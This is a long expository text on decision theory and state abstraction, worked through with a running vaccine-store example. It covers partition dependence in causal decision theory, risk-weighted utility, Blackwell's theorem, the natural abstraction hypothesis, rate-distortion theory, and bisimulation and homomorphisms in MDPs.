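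Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, aim only to handle choices among finitely many options with finitely many consequences. Savage's proof assumes that every consequence has a *constant act*, one that produces it in every state. For the omelet, this would require an act that makes a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu weaken this assumption by showing that two constant acts of different value are enough to define utilities for such choices.

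Preferences over a finite model such as the omelet usually leave the probabilities partly undetermined. Savage's sixth axiom determines them fully by requiring that events can be divided into very small pieces. Gaifman and Liu also prove that if a finite model satisfies the first five axioms and has probabilities that match its comparisons of likelihood, one can split its states into countably many finer ones so that the sixth axiom holds too. The old acts, carried over to the finer states, keep their ranking, and the list of consequences stays the same. The splitting is like adding a long series of coin tosses to the description of the store, since the new detail doesn't change what anything is worth. The theorem does not cover the discovery that intact vaccine comes in two strengths, because that discovery splits a consequence.

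### Causal decision theory and the choice of partition

So far each option has had its own probabilities for the cells. Some formulas in causal decision theory use the same probabilities for every option, and then even a partition that keeps all of the goal's distinctions can give the wrong answer. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and ignores what the act is merely evidence for. One formula for an act *A* is

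*EU*(*A*) = Σ_S *P*(*S*)*U*(*A* and *S*),

where *P*(*S*) is the probability of state *S* whichever act the agent chooses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the philosopher David Lewis noticed that if each state groups together worlds of equal utility, every act gets the same score. Suppose the manager uses the states "the vaccine ends up intact" and "the vaccine ends up spoiled", and before choosing gives the first a probability of 0.7. Running the generator scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and so does doing nothing. These states are exactly the cells of the manager's goal partition.

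Lewis's solution was to use only *dependency hypotheses*, which specify how the things the agent cares about depend on the agent's acts. For the store, these might be that the vaccine survives with or without the generator (probability 0.40), that it survives only with the generator (0.55), and that it spoils either way (0.05). The generator then correctly scores 0.95 and doing nothing 0.40.

A poor choice of states can also reverse a ranking. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take one box, and nothing if it predicted two. The table shows the payoffs with two pairs of states.

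| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose utility is measured in dollars, the agent considers both choices and both predictions equally likely, and the predictor is right with probability 0.9. With the states "predicted one box" and "predicted two boxes", the formula gives 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both. With the states "right" and "wrong", it gives 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 for one box and 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000 for both. A commenter in the online discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence* points out the error in assigning "right" the same probability for both acts: the agent's choice affects whether the prediction is right, but not what the predictor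 predicted.

The philosopher Howard Sobel avoids the problem by replacing the utility of "*A* and *S*" with the utility of *A* given *S*, which is the utility of what *A* would produce if *S* is in fact the case. If the prediction is right, the agent is equally likely to be a one-boxer whom the predictor expected to take one box or a two-boxer whom it expected to take two. Taking both boxes would then yield 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000. The result is the same if the prediction is wrong, so the total for taking both boxes is 501,000, against 500,000 for taking one. Sobel proved that this version gives the same answer for any partition of states.

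Joyce changes the probabilities as well. To evaluate *A*, Joyce moves the probability of each world in which the agent does not perform *A* to nearby worlds in which the agent does, which gives a new distribution *Pᴬ*. The value of *A* in state *S* is the average utility of the worlds *W* in *S*, weighted by *Pᴬ*(*W* given *S*). Averaging again over the states gives

Σ_S *Pᴬ*(*S*) Σ_W *Pᴬ*(*W* given *S*)*u*(*W*) = Σ_W *Pᴬ*(*W*)*u*(*W*).

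The states do not appear on the right-hand side, so the partition can't matter. In Newcomb's problem, moving the agent to a world with two boxes does not change the prediction. The prediction is therefore right with probability 0.5, and taking both boxes again scores 501,000.

Joyce's equation has the same form as the one for *EU*(*a*) above, with a separate average for each act in each cell. It also needs the same information, namely the utilities of the worlds and how likely the act makes them. The commenter in *Decision theory and partition dependence* concludes that the gain is cosmetic, since the causal facts have to enter through either the choice of states or the probabilities. Sobel's and Joyce's formulas don't save any work, but they remove the risk of choosing unsuitable states, which in Lewis's formula give a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

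### Risk-weighted utility

All these methods replace a group of states by an average. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility makes this harder. In Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, the description is that an outcome's weight depends on its own probability and on the probability of a strictly better one. For outcomes with utilities *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ ≤ … ≤ *uₙ*, the value of an option is

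*u*₁ + *r*(*P*(*u*₂ or better))(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*P*(*uₙ*))(*uₙ* − *uₙ*₋₁).

The function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula reduces to expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

For such a person, option A, the refrigerator, is worth 0.90² × 0.6 + 0.72² × 0.5, or about 0.745. Suppose the manager merges spoiled and weakened vaccine into one cell, "below full strength". Within that cell, weakened vaccine has probability 0.18 / 0.28, or about 0.64, so the cell's risk-weighted value on its own is about 0.25. If the manager uses that number for the whole cell, A's value falls to about 0.69, although nothing about the refrigerator has changed.

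The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that people who follow Buchak's theory lose an important way to simplify decisions, because the value of one part of an option can depend on the rest of it. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two batches the manager receives, and the heads batch is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. The cautious manager would exchange the heads batch for as little as a sure 0.5 if the tails batch is worth 0, but would want about 0.83 if the tails batch is worth 2. The manager would therefore accept a sure 0.6 in the first case and refuse it in the second. For an expected-utility maximiser, the heads batch is worth 1 in both cases.

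Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that some merges still keep the ranking of options. An event is *contiguous* for an option if it includes every state whose utility lies strictly between the event's lowest and highest. In an example from Briggs, someone considers buying a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Buying it is worth −50, −30 or −45 in the three cursed states and 10, 30 or 15 in the others. Every cursed state is worse than every uncursed one, so the buyer can divide the problem by whether the yogurt is cursed and consider each half separately. The buyer can't divide it by whether there is a topping, because the values with and without a topping overlap.

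The merged cell in option A is contiguous, so it has a correct value. In the formula, spoiled and weakened vaccine together contribute 0.6 × (0.90² − 0.72²), or about 0.175. Dividing by the cell's total weight, 1 − 0.72², gives about 0.363, and a manager who uses this value for the cell gets the original 0.745. The value remains correct if full-strength vaccine becomes more valuable, but not if it becomes more likely. Buchak accepts a similar limit for problems divided into more than two events, where the value of each event depends only on its own states as long as the probabilities of all the events stay fixed.

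Buchak grants that the theory makes decisions harder to simplify, but argues that the merges it allows are the natural ones, since a buyer should care more about a curse than about a topping. However, this example favours the argument. Contiguity depends on the option, so when a manager compares several options, a cell may be contiguous for one and not for another. An insurance policy that pays most for spoiled vaccine, a little for full-strength vaccine and nothing for weakened vaccine would separate the two states that option A allowed the manager to merge.

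Merging states of equal utility still keeps the ranking of options under Buchak's theory, because the formula uses only the utilities and their probabilities. A cruder error bound also holds. If the coarse model's value for each state is within *d* of its true utility, every option's risk-weighted value is within *d* of the correct one, since raising all utilities by *d* raises the result by exactly *d*. So if the coarse values of two options differ by more than 2*d*, the coarse model ranks them correctly. With intact vaccine valued at 0.85, *d* is 0.25. The cautious manager's coarse values are then about 0.77 for the freezer and 0.14 for doing nothing. They differ by 0.63, which is more than 0.5, so the freezer is the better option whatever the strength of the vaccine.

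## Choosing which distinctions to keep when there is room for few

A manager uses a model both to rank options by their outcomes and to tell what situation the store is in before acting, and these uses can require different distinctions. To evaluate outcomes, the manager needs to separate states of different utility, but to choose an act, it is enough to separate states that call for different acts. States of equal utility may call for different acts, as with the earlier pair of histories that ended in cold and warm air. States of different utility may also call for the same act. If the manager's utility is the number of intact doses, a warm store with 100 doses and one with 1,000 differ in utility, but the generator is the best choice in both.

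### A model with a limited number of signals

Often there is too little room even for the distinctions that matter to the choice. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, studies this problem with a simple model. An *encoder* φ turns each state *x* into one of *k* signals, and the agent picks an act after seeing only the signal. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the state and *U*(*x*, *a*) the expected utility of act *a* in it. The encoder is worth the most that any rule π for choosing acts from signals can achieve:

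*V*(φ) = max_π Σₓ *p*(*x*)*U*(*x*, π(φ(*x*))).

An encoder that always sends the same signal for the same state amounts to a partition of the states into at most *k* cells. Encoders can also choose signals at random, but this never beats the best partition, because once the agent has fixed an act for each signal, the encoder can assign each state to the signal whose act suits it best. The limit on signals matters only if there are fewer signals than states and fewer than acts. Otherwise the agent can always learn which act is best.

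If there are at least *k* acts, any partition into *k* cells is the best one for some goal. We can construct the goal by assigning a different act to each cell and making each act worth 1 in the states of its own cell and 0 elsewhere. The partition then earns 1 in every state. Another encoder can match this only if it never sends the same signal from two different cells, so with only *k* signals it must be the same partition. For example, if the manager's only task is to order paint that matches the store's walls, the best thing to report is the colour of the walls.

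Adding one more signal can also change the best partition completely. In a version of an example from *Natural Abstraction*, a leak is equally likely to be in any of 12 places, arranged in three rows and four columns. Sealing the right row earns 4, sealing the right column earns 5, and sealing the wrong one earns nothing. With three signals, the best encoder reports the row and earns 4, because three signals can't distinguish all four columns and reporting columns would earn at most 3.75. With four signals, the best encoder reports the column and earns 5. The row and the column carry no information about each other, so the best encoder with four signals discards everything that the best encoder with three reported.

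### Blackwell's theorem

Some encoders are better than others whatever the goal. Encoder B is a *garbling* of encoder A if someone who sees only A's signals could imitate B by merging, relabelling or randomising them. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that A is at least as good as B for every decision problem if and only if B is a garbling of A. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains the easy direction, that a garbling is never better than the original. An agent with A can garble its signals and then follow whatever rule it would have used with B.

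The other half of the proof uses geometry. Each rule for choosing acts gives a joint distribution over states and acts, and the distributions that an encoder makes possible form a convex set. If encoder A is not a garbling of encoder B, an agent with A can produce a distribution outside B's set by treating A's signals as the acts. A plane separates this distribution from B's set, and the plane's coefficients are the utilities of a goal for which A is better.

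The probabilities of the states don't affect the comparison, as long as none is zero. Changing a state's probability from *p*(*x*) to *q*(*x*) has the same effect as multiplying its utilities by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), and the theorem already covers every utility function (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014, *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*). The number of acts does matter, because with three or more states, one encoder can be at least as good as another for every choice between two acts and still be worse for some choice among three.

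For partitions, garbling is coarsening, so one partition is at least as good as another for every goal only if it refines the other. When neither refines the other, which one is better depends on the goal. This is always the case for two different partitions with the same number of cells. Four states have 15 partitions, which form 105 pairs, and in 60 of those pairs neither partition refines the other.

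The amount of information doesn't determine which distinctions to keep either. An example from Rauh and colleagues can be applied to a store with a warning light. The store is empty with probability 3/8, holds a batch that needs cooling with probability 3/8, and holds one that needs warming with probability 1/4. The manager can cool or warm, and earns 1 for doing what a batch needs and nothing if the store is empty. The table gives the probability that the light is on for each of two possible sensors.

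| | Empty | Needs cooling | Needs warming | Information about the state | Best expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.31 bits | 1/2 |
| Sensor 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.66 bits | 3/8 |

Sensor 2 carries about twice as much information as sensor 1, but much of it is about whether the store is empty, and the manager's choice makes no difference when the store is empty. Sensor 1 behaves as sensor 2 would if its input did not distinguish an empty store from one that needs cooling. Blurring a sensor's input can help, even though blurring its output never can.

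### Two goals that need different partitions

Suppose the air is cold or warm and the door is open or closed, with all four combinations equally likely. A manager in a distant office sees one lamp, which is on or off, and decides whether to start the generator and whether to send a guard. The generator should run only if the air is warm, and the guard should go only if the door is open. A manager who puts the vaccine first values the right generator decision at 3 and the right guard decision at 1. A manager who puts security first reverses these values.

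| What the lamp reports | Vaccine first | Security first |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the air is warm | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Whether the door is open | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Whether the air is warm and the door is open | 3 | 3 |
| Whether exactly one of these is true | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, the vaccine manager always gets the generator right and gets the guard right half the time, which is worth 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. The third row stands for all four partitions that single out one state, and together the rows cover every way to divide four states into two cells. The vaccine manager does best with a lamp for the air, and the security manager does best with a lamp for the door. Their opposite preferences prove that neither partition is a garbling of the other. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) states this consequence of Blackwell's theorem.

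With full information, the two managers would do the same thing in every state. A list of the best act for each state is therefore not enough to design the lamp. The designer also needs to know how bad each mistake would be.

### When different goals keep the same information

Part of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of agents will come to use the same concepts. *Natural Abstraction* examines when this is true in the signal model. Blackwell's theorem guarantees very little agreement, so the post restricts what the goals can be about.

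The first restriction is that every goal concerns only one part of the world, such as the air temperature, and the agent's observations are evidence about that part. The agent can then merge observations that imply the same probabilities for the temperature and still do as well on all these goals as it would with full information. If it has too few signals to keep the remaining distinctions, no single encoder is best for all the goals.

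Agreement can go further if the goals also concern the same outcomes and the same acts lead to them. One encoder is then at least as good as another for every goal exactly when it lets the agent produce every distribution over outcomes that the other does. In a game adapted from one of the post's examples, a machine shows one of four digits and one of five letters, and the player names a prize and guesses either the digit or the letter. A correct letter always wins the named prize, a correct digit wins it 99% of the time, and a wrong guess wins nothing. Whichever prize a player wants, it is best to learn the digit with four signals and the letter with five. Players with different goals therefore agree when they have the same number of signals, but a player with four signals and a player with five keep unrelated information.

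Players can also stop agreeing on which distinctions to keep as the number of signals grows. Suppose the letter is replaced by a number from 1 to 10. Guessing the digit still wins any prize 99% of the time. Guessing both the digit and the number always works if both are right, but wins only the prize with that number. With four signals, everyone should learn the digit. A player with a fifth signal should reserve it for a state that shows the number of the prize they most want, so players who want prize 7 and prize 3 will use it differently. This disagreement matters little because the digit alone already wins 99% of the time.

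The post also compares encoders when goals are drawn at random and all relabellings of the outcomes are equally likely. One encoder does at least as well on average as another if the outcome distributions it allows include a relabelled copy of all those the other allows. Counting how many goals favour each encoder is less reliable. In one example from the post, more goals favour the first of three encoders over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

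As the post acknowledges, these results support only a weak form of the hypothesis, which is that some ways of grouping states are more widely useful than others. The model treats states as a bare list, without the near and distant parts that Wentworth and Lorell's result about the temperature of a gas relies on. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends a similarly modest view by analogy with sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes under similar pressures. Agents may converge on an abstraction in the same way, but they could stop agreeing if their design or training changes. Someone who gives a goal to another agent therefore can't assume that the agent will already have kept the distinctions the goal needs.

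### The least information for a given loss

Counting signals is a crude way to measure room, because a signal that is almost never sent counts as much as one sent half the time. *Rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon founded, measures room in bits of *mutual information*, the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about the state. It asks how few bits can keep the average loss below a chosen limit *D*:

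*R*(*D*) = min *I*(state; signal), subject to average loss ≤ *D*.

The loss here is the utility lost by acting on the signal instead of the state, whereas engineers often define it as the error in a reconstructed sound or image.

Suppose the air is equally likely to be cold or warm each day, and a wrong decision about the generator causes a loss of 1. Avoiding all loss takes 1 bit a day. If the manager accepts an average loss of 0.1 a day, the minimum is 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.53 bits a day. The store can get close to this by reporting on many days together, using about 53 bits for every 100 days. Random encoders are useful in this theory because occasional random errors reduce the information sent.

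*Learning telic-controllable state representations* applies a related trade-off to telic states, the classes of equally desirable distributions described earlier. The paper measures how far, in bits, an agent must change its policy to reach each class. A set of classes is *telic-controllable* if the agent can reach every class from its default policy through a finite series of policy changes, each no larger than a fixed limit. If a class is out of reach, the paper's algorithm adds an intermediate class between it and the default.

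The paper's example is a random walk of 30 steps that starts at 0. The agent chooses the mean and standard deviation of its steps, which are 0 and 1 by default. It wants to finish between 1 and 3 and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1, but it only notices when the two probabilities differ by at least 0.1. This gives three classes of policy: good, bad and indifferent. The paper reports that the agent can reach all three with changes of at most 1 bit per step, but that it cannot reach the good class when the centre of the target moves from 2 to 2.5. The algorithm then adds a class around a policy with mean 1.37 and standard deviation 1.15, from which the agent can reach the target class.

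These numbers don't fit the paper's formulas. Thirty steps with a mean of 1.37 would take the agent to about 41, far past the target. A policy with mean 0.083 and standard deviation 0.5 favours the moved target by about 0.21, and the change requires only 0.46 bits per step, so the good class was always reachable. The example illustrates the algorithm but doesn't show that it was needed.

The algorithm also changes the goal so that it ranks the intermediate policies above the default one, whereas the agent was originally indifferent between them. The paper finds that finer classes are generally easier to reach. This is partly because an agent that notices smaller improvements can reach a better class with a smaller change, though that class is only slightly better. The paper also compares its curves to those of rate-distortion theory.

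Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses the theory to decide how detailed a model should be while an agent is still learning. The method compresses states and actions together in an MDP. Its loss measures how much two state-action pairs differ in their rewards and in where they lead, using a graded version of bisimulation. Rosas proves that the error in the agent's estimate of the best achievable value is at most

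(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The learning error is what remains to be solved within the coarse model, and the abstraction error comes from the coarseness itself. Once the learning error is the smaller of the two, more practice with the same model brings little improvement, so the agent should switch to a finer one.

Rosas tested this rule on three small tasks. In Four Rooms, the agent walks to a goal in one of four connected rooms. In Taxi, it collects and delivers a passenger, and in DoorKey, it needs a key to get through a door. The table compares how much of each task's detail remained when the agent's policy first became optimal with how much remained under the exact method, which merges only perfectly equivalent pairs.

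| | State-action pairs | Kept by exact merging | Kept by the adaptive rule | States kept | Actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95.2% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 86.4% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33.3% | 15.9% | 66.5% | 23.9% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20.1% | 13.3% | 37.3% | 35.7% |

The adaptive figure is the product of the last two columns. They show that Four Rooms has mostly redundant states and Taxi mostly redundant actions, since picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in a few places. In a fourth task, the agent maintains a ring of two to seven computers, each more likely to fail if its neighbours are down. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller share of the information to get within 1% of the reference performance. The information it kept was mostly about local patterns of failure.

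The table's comparison somewhat favours the adaptive rule. The exact method's figures count classes, while the adaptive figures convert bits into an equivalent number of equally used classes, which is smaller than the actual number when some classes are rarely used. The exact method also preserves the value of every policy that treats merged pairs alike, whereas the adaptive rule was stopped as soon as the best policy was right, which is the weakest grade of preservation.

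The proof and the experiments also measure error differently. The bound depends on the worst error in any state, but the experiments switch models based on the average error, which is much easier to compute. Rosas shows that when all states have equal weight, the worst error can be as large as the average multiplied by the number of states. For the 416 states of Four Rooms, an average error of 0.01 guarantees only that no state's error exceeds 4.16. A model can therefore lose the distinctions for a rare state with almost no effect on the average, even if a mistake in that state would be disastrous.

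## Adding time: bisimulation and the distinctions that predict reward

The two cells of the store's goal partition, intact and spoiled, are enough to evaluate a plan if someone supplies the probability of every history. But a planner has to work out those probabilities from the model. Air temperature has no value in itself, but a model without it can't predict whether the store will be intact or spoiled next.

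The same problem arises in CartPole, a standard reinforcement-learning task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* that the present reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but that predicting later rewards also requires their velocities.

Suppose the store changes in steps, according to these rules:

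- If the air is warm now, the vaccine is spoiled at the next step. Spoiled vaccine stays spoiled.
- The manager can "close", which shuts the door at once, or "wait", which leaves it as it is.
- If the door is then open, the air is warm at the next step. Otherwise it is cold.
- The walls never change colour.
- The reward is 1 for each step in which the vaccine is intact and 0 for each step in which it is spoiled.

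From state 3 (intact, cold, open, white), waiting leads to state 7 (intact, warm, open, white) and closing leads to state 1 (intact, cold, closed, white). In state 7 it is too late to act, because the air is already warm.

### Lumpability

A manager who always waits turns the store into a *Markov chain*, which is an MDP without choices. Suppose the eight intact states are equally likely at the start. The air is warm in half of them, so the vaccine survives the first step with probability 1/2. Half of the surviving batches are behind an open door and now sit in warm air, so the chance of surviving the second step is again 1/2. The other half are in cold air behind a closed door and stay intact forever. A model with only the cells "intact" and "spoiled" must use the same chance of survival for every step. If that chance is 1/2, the model predicts about a 0.001 chance that the vaccine is intact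 after ten steps, but the true chance is 0.25.

John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell worked out when merging states avoids this problem in *Finite Markov Chains* (1960). A chain is *lumpable* with respect to a partition if, for every pair of cells *C* and *D*, all states in *C* have the same total probability of moving into *D*. These shared probabilities are the transition probabilities of the coarse chain (Atay, Banisch et al., *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, 2016).

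Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which never has two nice days in a row. Rain and snow are equally likely after a nice day. After rain or snow, the same weather continues with probability 1/2, and each of the other two kinds follows with probability 1/4. Rain and snow can merge into "bad weather", because a nice day follows either with probability 1/4. Nice weather and snow can't merge, because the chance of rain is 1/2 after a nice day and 1/4 after snow. The merged chain of nice and bad weather also gives the right long-run frequency of nice days, one in five.

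If a chain is lumpable, the coarse process is Markov from every starting distribution, meaning that its next cell depends only on its present one. If the chain is not lumpable, the coarse process is not Markov from at least some starting distributions, according to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026). It may still be Markov from others, and a model-builder who tests only those can miss a useful distinction. For example, suppose a fair coin toss decides one day in advance whether the power will be on, and the full state records today's power and tomorrow's. A record of today's power alone is a series of independent coin tosses, which is Markov. But the partition by today's power fails Kemeny and Snell's test, because two states with power today can have different chances of power tomorrow. It also leaves out useful information, since a manager who knew the power would be off tomorrow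 could fetch ice today.

### Bisimulation and how to find it

Bisimulation extends lumpability to models with actions and rewards. A partition of an MDP's states is a *bisimulation* if any two states *s* and *t* in the same cell satisfy, for every action *a* and every cell *C*,

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*t*, *a*) and *P*(*C* given *s*, *a*) = *P*(*C* given *t*, *a*).

Robin Milner and David Park introduced bisimulation around 1980 in the study of computer programs that run at the same time, as Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*. Dean and Givan (1997) applied it to MDPs in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, and Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) developed the theory further in *Equivalence notions and model minimization in Markov decision processes*.

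An MDP can have many bisimulations. Putting every state in a cell of its own always gives one, though it saves nothing. The useful one is the coarsest, which has the fewest cells, and two states are *bisimilar* if they share a cell in it. The definition doesn't show how to find this partition, because the condition on probabilities refers to the very cells one is looking for. Dean and Givan's algorithm starts with too few cells and splits them only when it has to:

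1. Put two states in the same cell if they have the same reward for every action.
2. Pick a cell *C*, a cell *D* and an action. For each state in *C*, add up the probabilities that the action leads to a state in *D*.
3. If these totals differ, split *C*, keeping states with equal totals together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no choice of cells and action produces a split.

For the store, step 1 gives the two cells of the goal partition, intact {1–8} and spoiled {9–16}. The spoiled cell never splits, because every action from its states leads back into the cell. In the intact cell, waiting leads to spoiled vaccine with probability 0 from states 1 to 4 and with probability 1 from states 5 to 8. The intact cell therefore splits into intact-cold and intact-warm, giving three cells in total.

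The intact-warm cell stays whole, because both actions lead to spoiled vaccine from all four of its states. The intact-cold cell splits again, since waiting leads to intact-warm from states 3 and 4, where the door is open, but not from states 1 and 2, where it is closed. There are now four cells, and no further check produces a split.

| Cell | States | Reward | "Wait" leads to | "Close" leads to |
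|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, cold, closed | 1, 2 | 1 | The same cell | The same cell |
| Intact, cold, open | 3, 4 | 1 | Intact, warm | Intact, cold, closed |
| Intact, warm | 5–8 | 1 | Spoiled | Spoiled |
| Spoiled | 9–16 | 0 | Spoiled | Spoiled |

Wall colour never splits a cell, because two states that differ only in colour have the same reward, and any action takes them to two states that again differ only in colour.

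The order of the splits doesn't affect the result. Suppose *s* and *t* share a cell, but some action takes them into cell *D* with different total probabilities. In any bisimulation that refines the current partition, *D* is a union of cells. If *s* and *t* shared a cell of that bisimulation, they would have equal probabilities of moving into each of those cells, and so into *D*. Every such bisimulation must therefore separate them. Every bisimulation must also separate states with different rewards, so the algorithm makes only the splits that all bisimulations share, and it stops at the coarsest one. Each split adds at least one cell, so there are fewer splits than cells in the final partition.

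### Dropping whole features

A quicker method looks for features that can never influence the reward. Guo and Leong (2010), in *An Analytic Characterization of Model Minimization in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a search that starts from the features in the reward and repeatedly adds whatever influences those already found. In the store, the reward depends on the vaccine's condition, the condition depends on the air, and the air depends on the door. The search never reaches wall colour, so the manager can leave it out of the model.

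That leaves three features and eight cells. The algorithm found only four cells, because a feature can matter in some states and not in others. The door matters only while the vaccine is intact and the air is cold. Guo and Leong use a larger example, in which a robot fetches coffee for someone and tries to stay dry. Six yes-or-no features give 64 states, and all six can affect the reward, so none can be dropped entirely. But once the robot is wet it stays wet, and the rain and its umbrella no longer matter, so the 32 states with a wet robot reduce to at most 8 cells.

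Dean and Givan prove that if the algorithm splits cells more finely than it needs to, the reduced MDP still leads to an optimal policy for the original. But finding the coarsest partition can be hard. Forty yes-or-no features give about a trillion states, so a program has to describe cells by logical formulas instead of listing their members. Dean and Givan show that the problem is then NP-hard, even when the final partition has a short description, so no known method is fast in every case. For models small enough to write out state by state, *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) gives a fast algorithm for deciding whether two MDPs are equivalent, but shows that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard.

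### What bisimulation guarantees

When a policy for the coarse model is used in the original MDP, it treats all states in a cell alike, and its expected reward is the same in both models. This holds for one step because states in a cell have equal rewards. If it holds for *n* steps, it also holds for *n* + 1, because states in a cell earn the same reward now and have the same chance of moving to each cell, where the remaining *n* steps have the same value in both models. With discounting, the value over an infinite horizon is the limit of these values, so it is also equal in both models. The coarse model therefore ranks all such policies correctly, whichever state the store starts in.

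The guarantee doesn't cover policies that treat states in one cell differently. Suppose the manager closes the door if the walls are white and waits if they are blue. State 3 then earns a reward of 1 at every step, while state 4 earns it only twice, even though the two states are bisimilar. *BiPACE* (2026), which uses bisimulation to train agents built on large language models, overstates the guarantee when it says that merging bisimilar states preserves values for every policy.

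The manager loses nothing by ignoring the colour. Bisimilar states have the same optimal value for each action, as *DeepMDP* (2019) describes, so an action that is best in one is also best in the other. Even a policy that uses the colour has an equivalent that doesn't. If states 3 and 4 are equally likely at the start, closing the door only when the walls are white gives the same lottery over reward histories as tossing a coin to decide, though the manager may have to remember the result of the toss.

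### Merging actions as well as states

Bisimulation compares actions by name, but actions with the same name can have very different effects in different states, as *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out. Suppose the manager works the door with a switch. In white stores "up" closes the door and "down" leaves it alone, and in blue stores the wiring is reversed. States 3 and 4 are no longer bisimilar, because "up" closes the door in one and not in the other. The coarsest bisimulation has five cells, although the colour affects only which way to push the switch.

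An *MDP homomorphism* removes this kind of difference. Ravindran and Barto (2001) introduced it in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, where their example is a square grid with the goal in one corner. The grid is symmetric about a diagonal, so moving east from one square can have the same effect as moving north from its mirror image. A homomorphism consists of a map *f* from states to coarse states and, for each state *s*, a map *gₛ* from actions to coarse actions. It has to satisfy two conditions:

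- The reward for *a* in *s* equals the coarse reward for *gₛ*(*a*) in *f*(*s*).
- The total probability that *a* leads from *s* to the states that *f* sends to a coarse state *C* equals the coarse probability of moving from *f*(*s*) to *C* under *gₛ*(*a*).

Bisimulation is the special case where every *gₛ* leaves the actions unchanged. For the store with the switch, *gₛ* maps "up" to "close" when the walls are white and to "wait" when they are blue, so the model has four cells again. *gₛ* can also merge two actions that do the same thing. In the original store, the choice between "wait" and "close" matters only in the cell "intact, cold, open". That cell needs two actions and the other three need one each, so the 32 combinations of state and action reduce to five.

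To use a policy from the coarse model, one has to *lift* it to the original. If a coarse action stands for several original ones, Ravindran and Barto divide its probability equally among them, though any other division would earn the same reward. They prove that lifting an optimal policy gives an optimal policy. In *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues extend the theory to infinitely many states and actions. The condition on probabilities then applies to the sets in the coarse model's sigma-algebra, since single states may all have probability zero. They also prove that every coarse policy, optimal or not, has the same value as its lifted version.

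### Telling states apart by formulas

Bisimulation can also be described by the questions that have different answers in different states. The computer scientists Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner devised a logic for systems without probabilities in which an action can lead to several states. Its formulas combine "true", "not", "and" and ⟨*a*⟩φ, which means that action *a* can lead to a state where the formula φ holds. They proved that two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas or, as *Positive Hennessy-Milner Logic for Branching Bisimulation* (2022) puts it, that two states differ exactly when some formula distinguishes them. Formulas of finite length are enough if each action can lead from each state to only finitely many states, a condition that *Modal Logic and the Approximation Induction Principle* (2009) calls image-finiteness.

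Kim Larsen and Arne Skou proved the probabilistic version. They replaced ⟨*a*⟩φ with ⟨*a*⟩ₚφ, which means that after action *a* the probability of φ is at least *p*. Later work shows that the probabilistic logic doesn't need "not", which is essential in the version without probabilities. Bernardo and Miculan (2016) prove in *Disjunctive Probabilistic Modal Logic is Enough for Bisimilarity on Reactive Probabilistic Systems* that "or" can also replace "and".

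These logics have no rewards, so for the store we add the basic formula "intact", which by itself separates the two cells of the goal partition. The formula ⟨wait⟩₁ intact, "after one wait the vaccine is certainly intact", is true in states 1 to 4 and false in states 5 to 8. The formula for two waits, ⟨wait⟩₁⟨wait⟩₁ intact, is true in states 1 and 2 and false in states 3 and 4. The three formulas concern the vaccine's condition after zero, one and two waits, and they make the same divisions as the algorithm, in the same order. No formula separates state 3 from state 4. Such a formula gives the manager a readable reason for keeping a distinction, and counterexample-guided refinement uses a similar idea to decide which cell to split.

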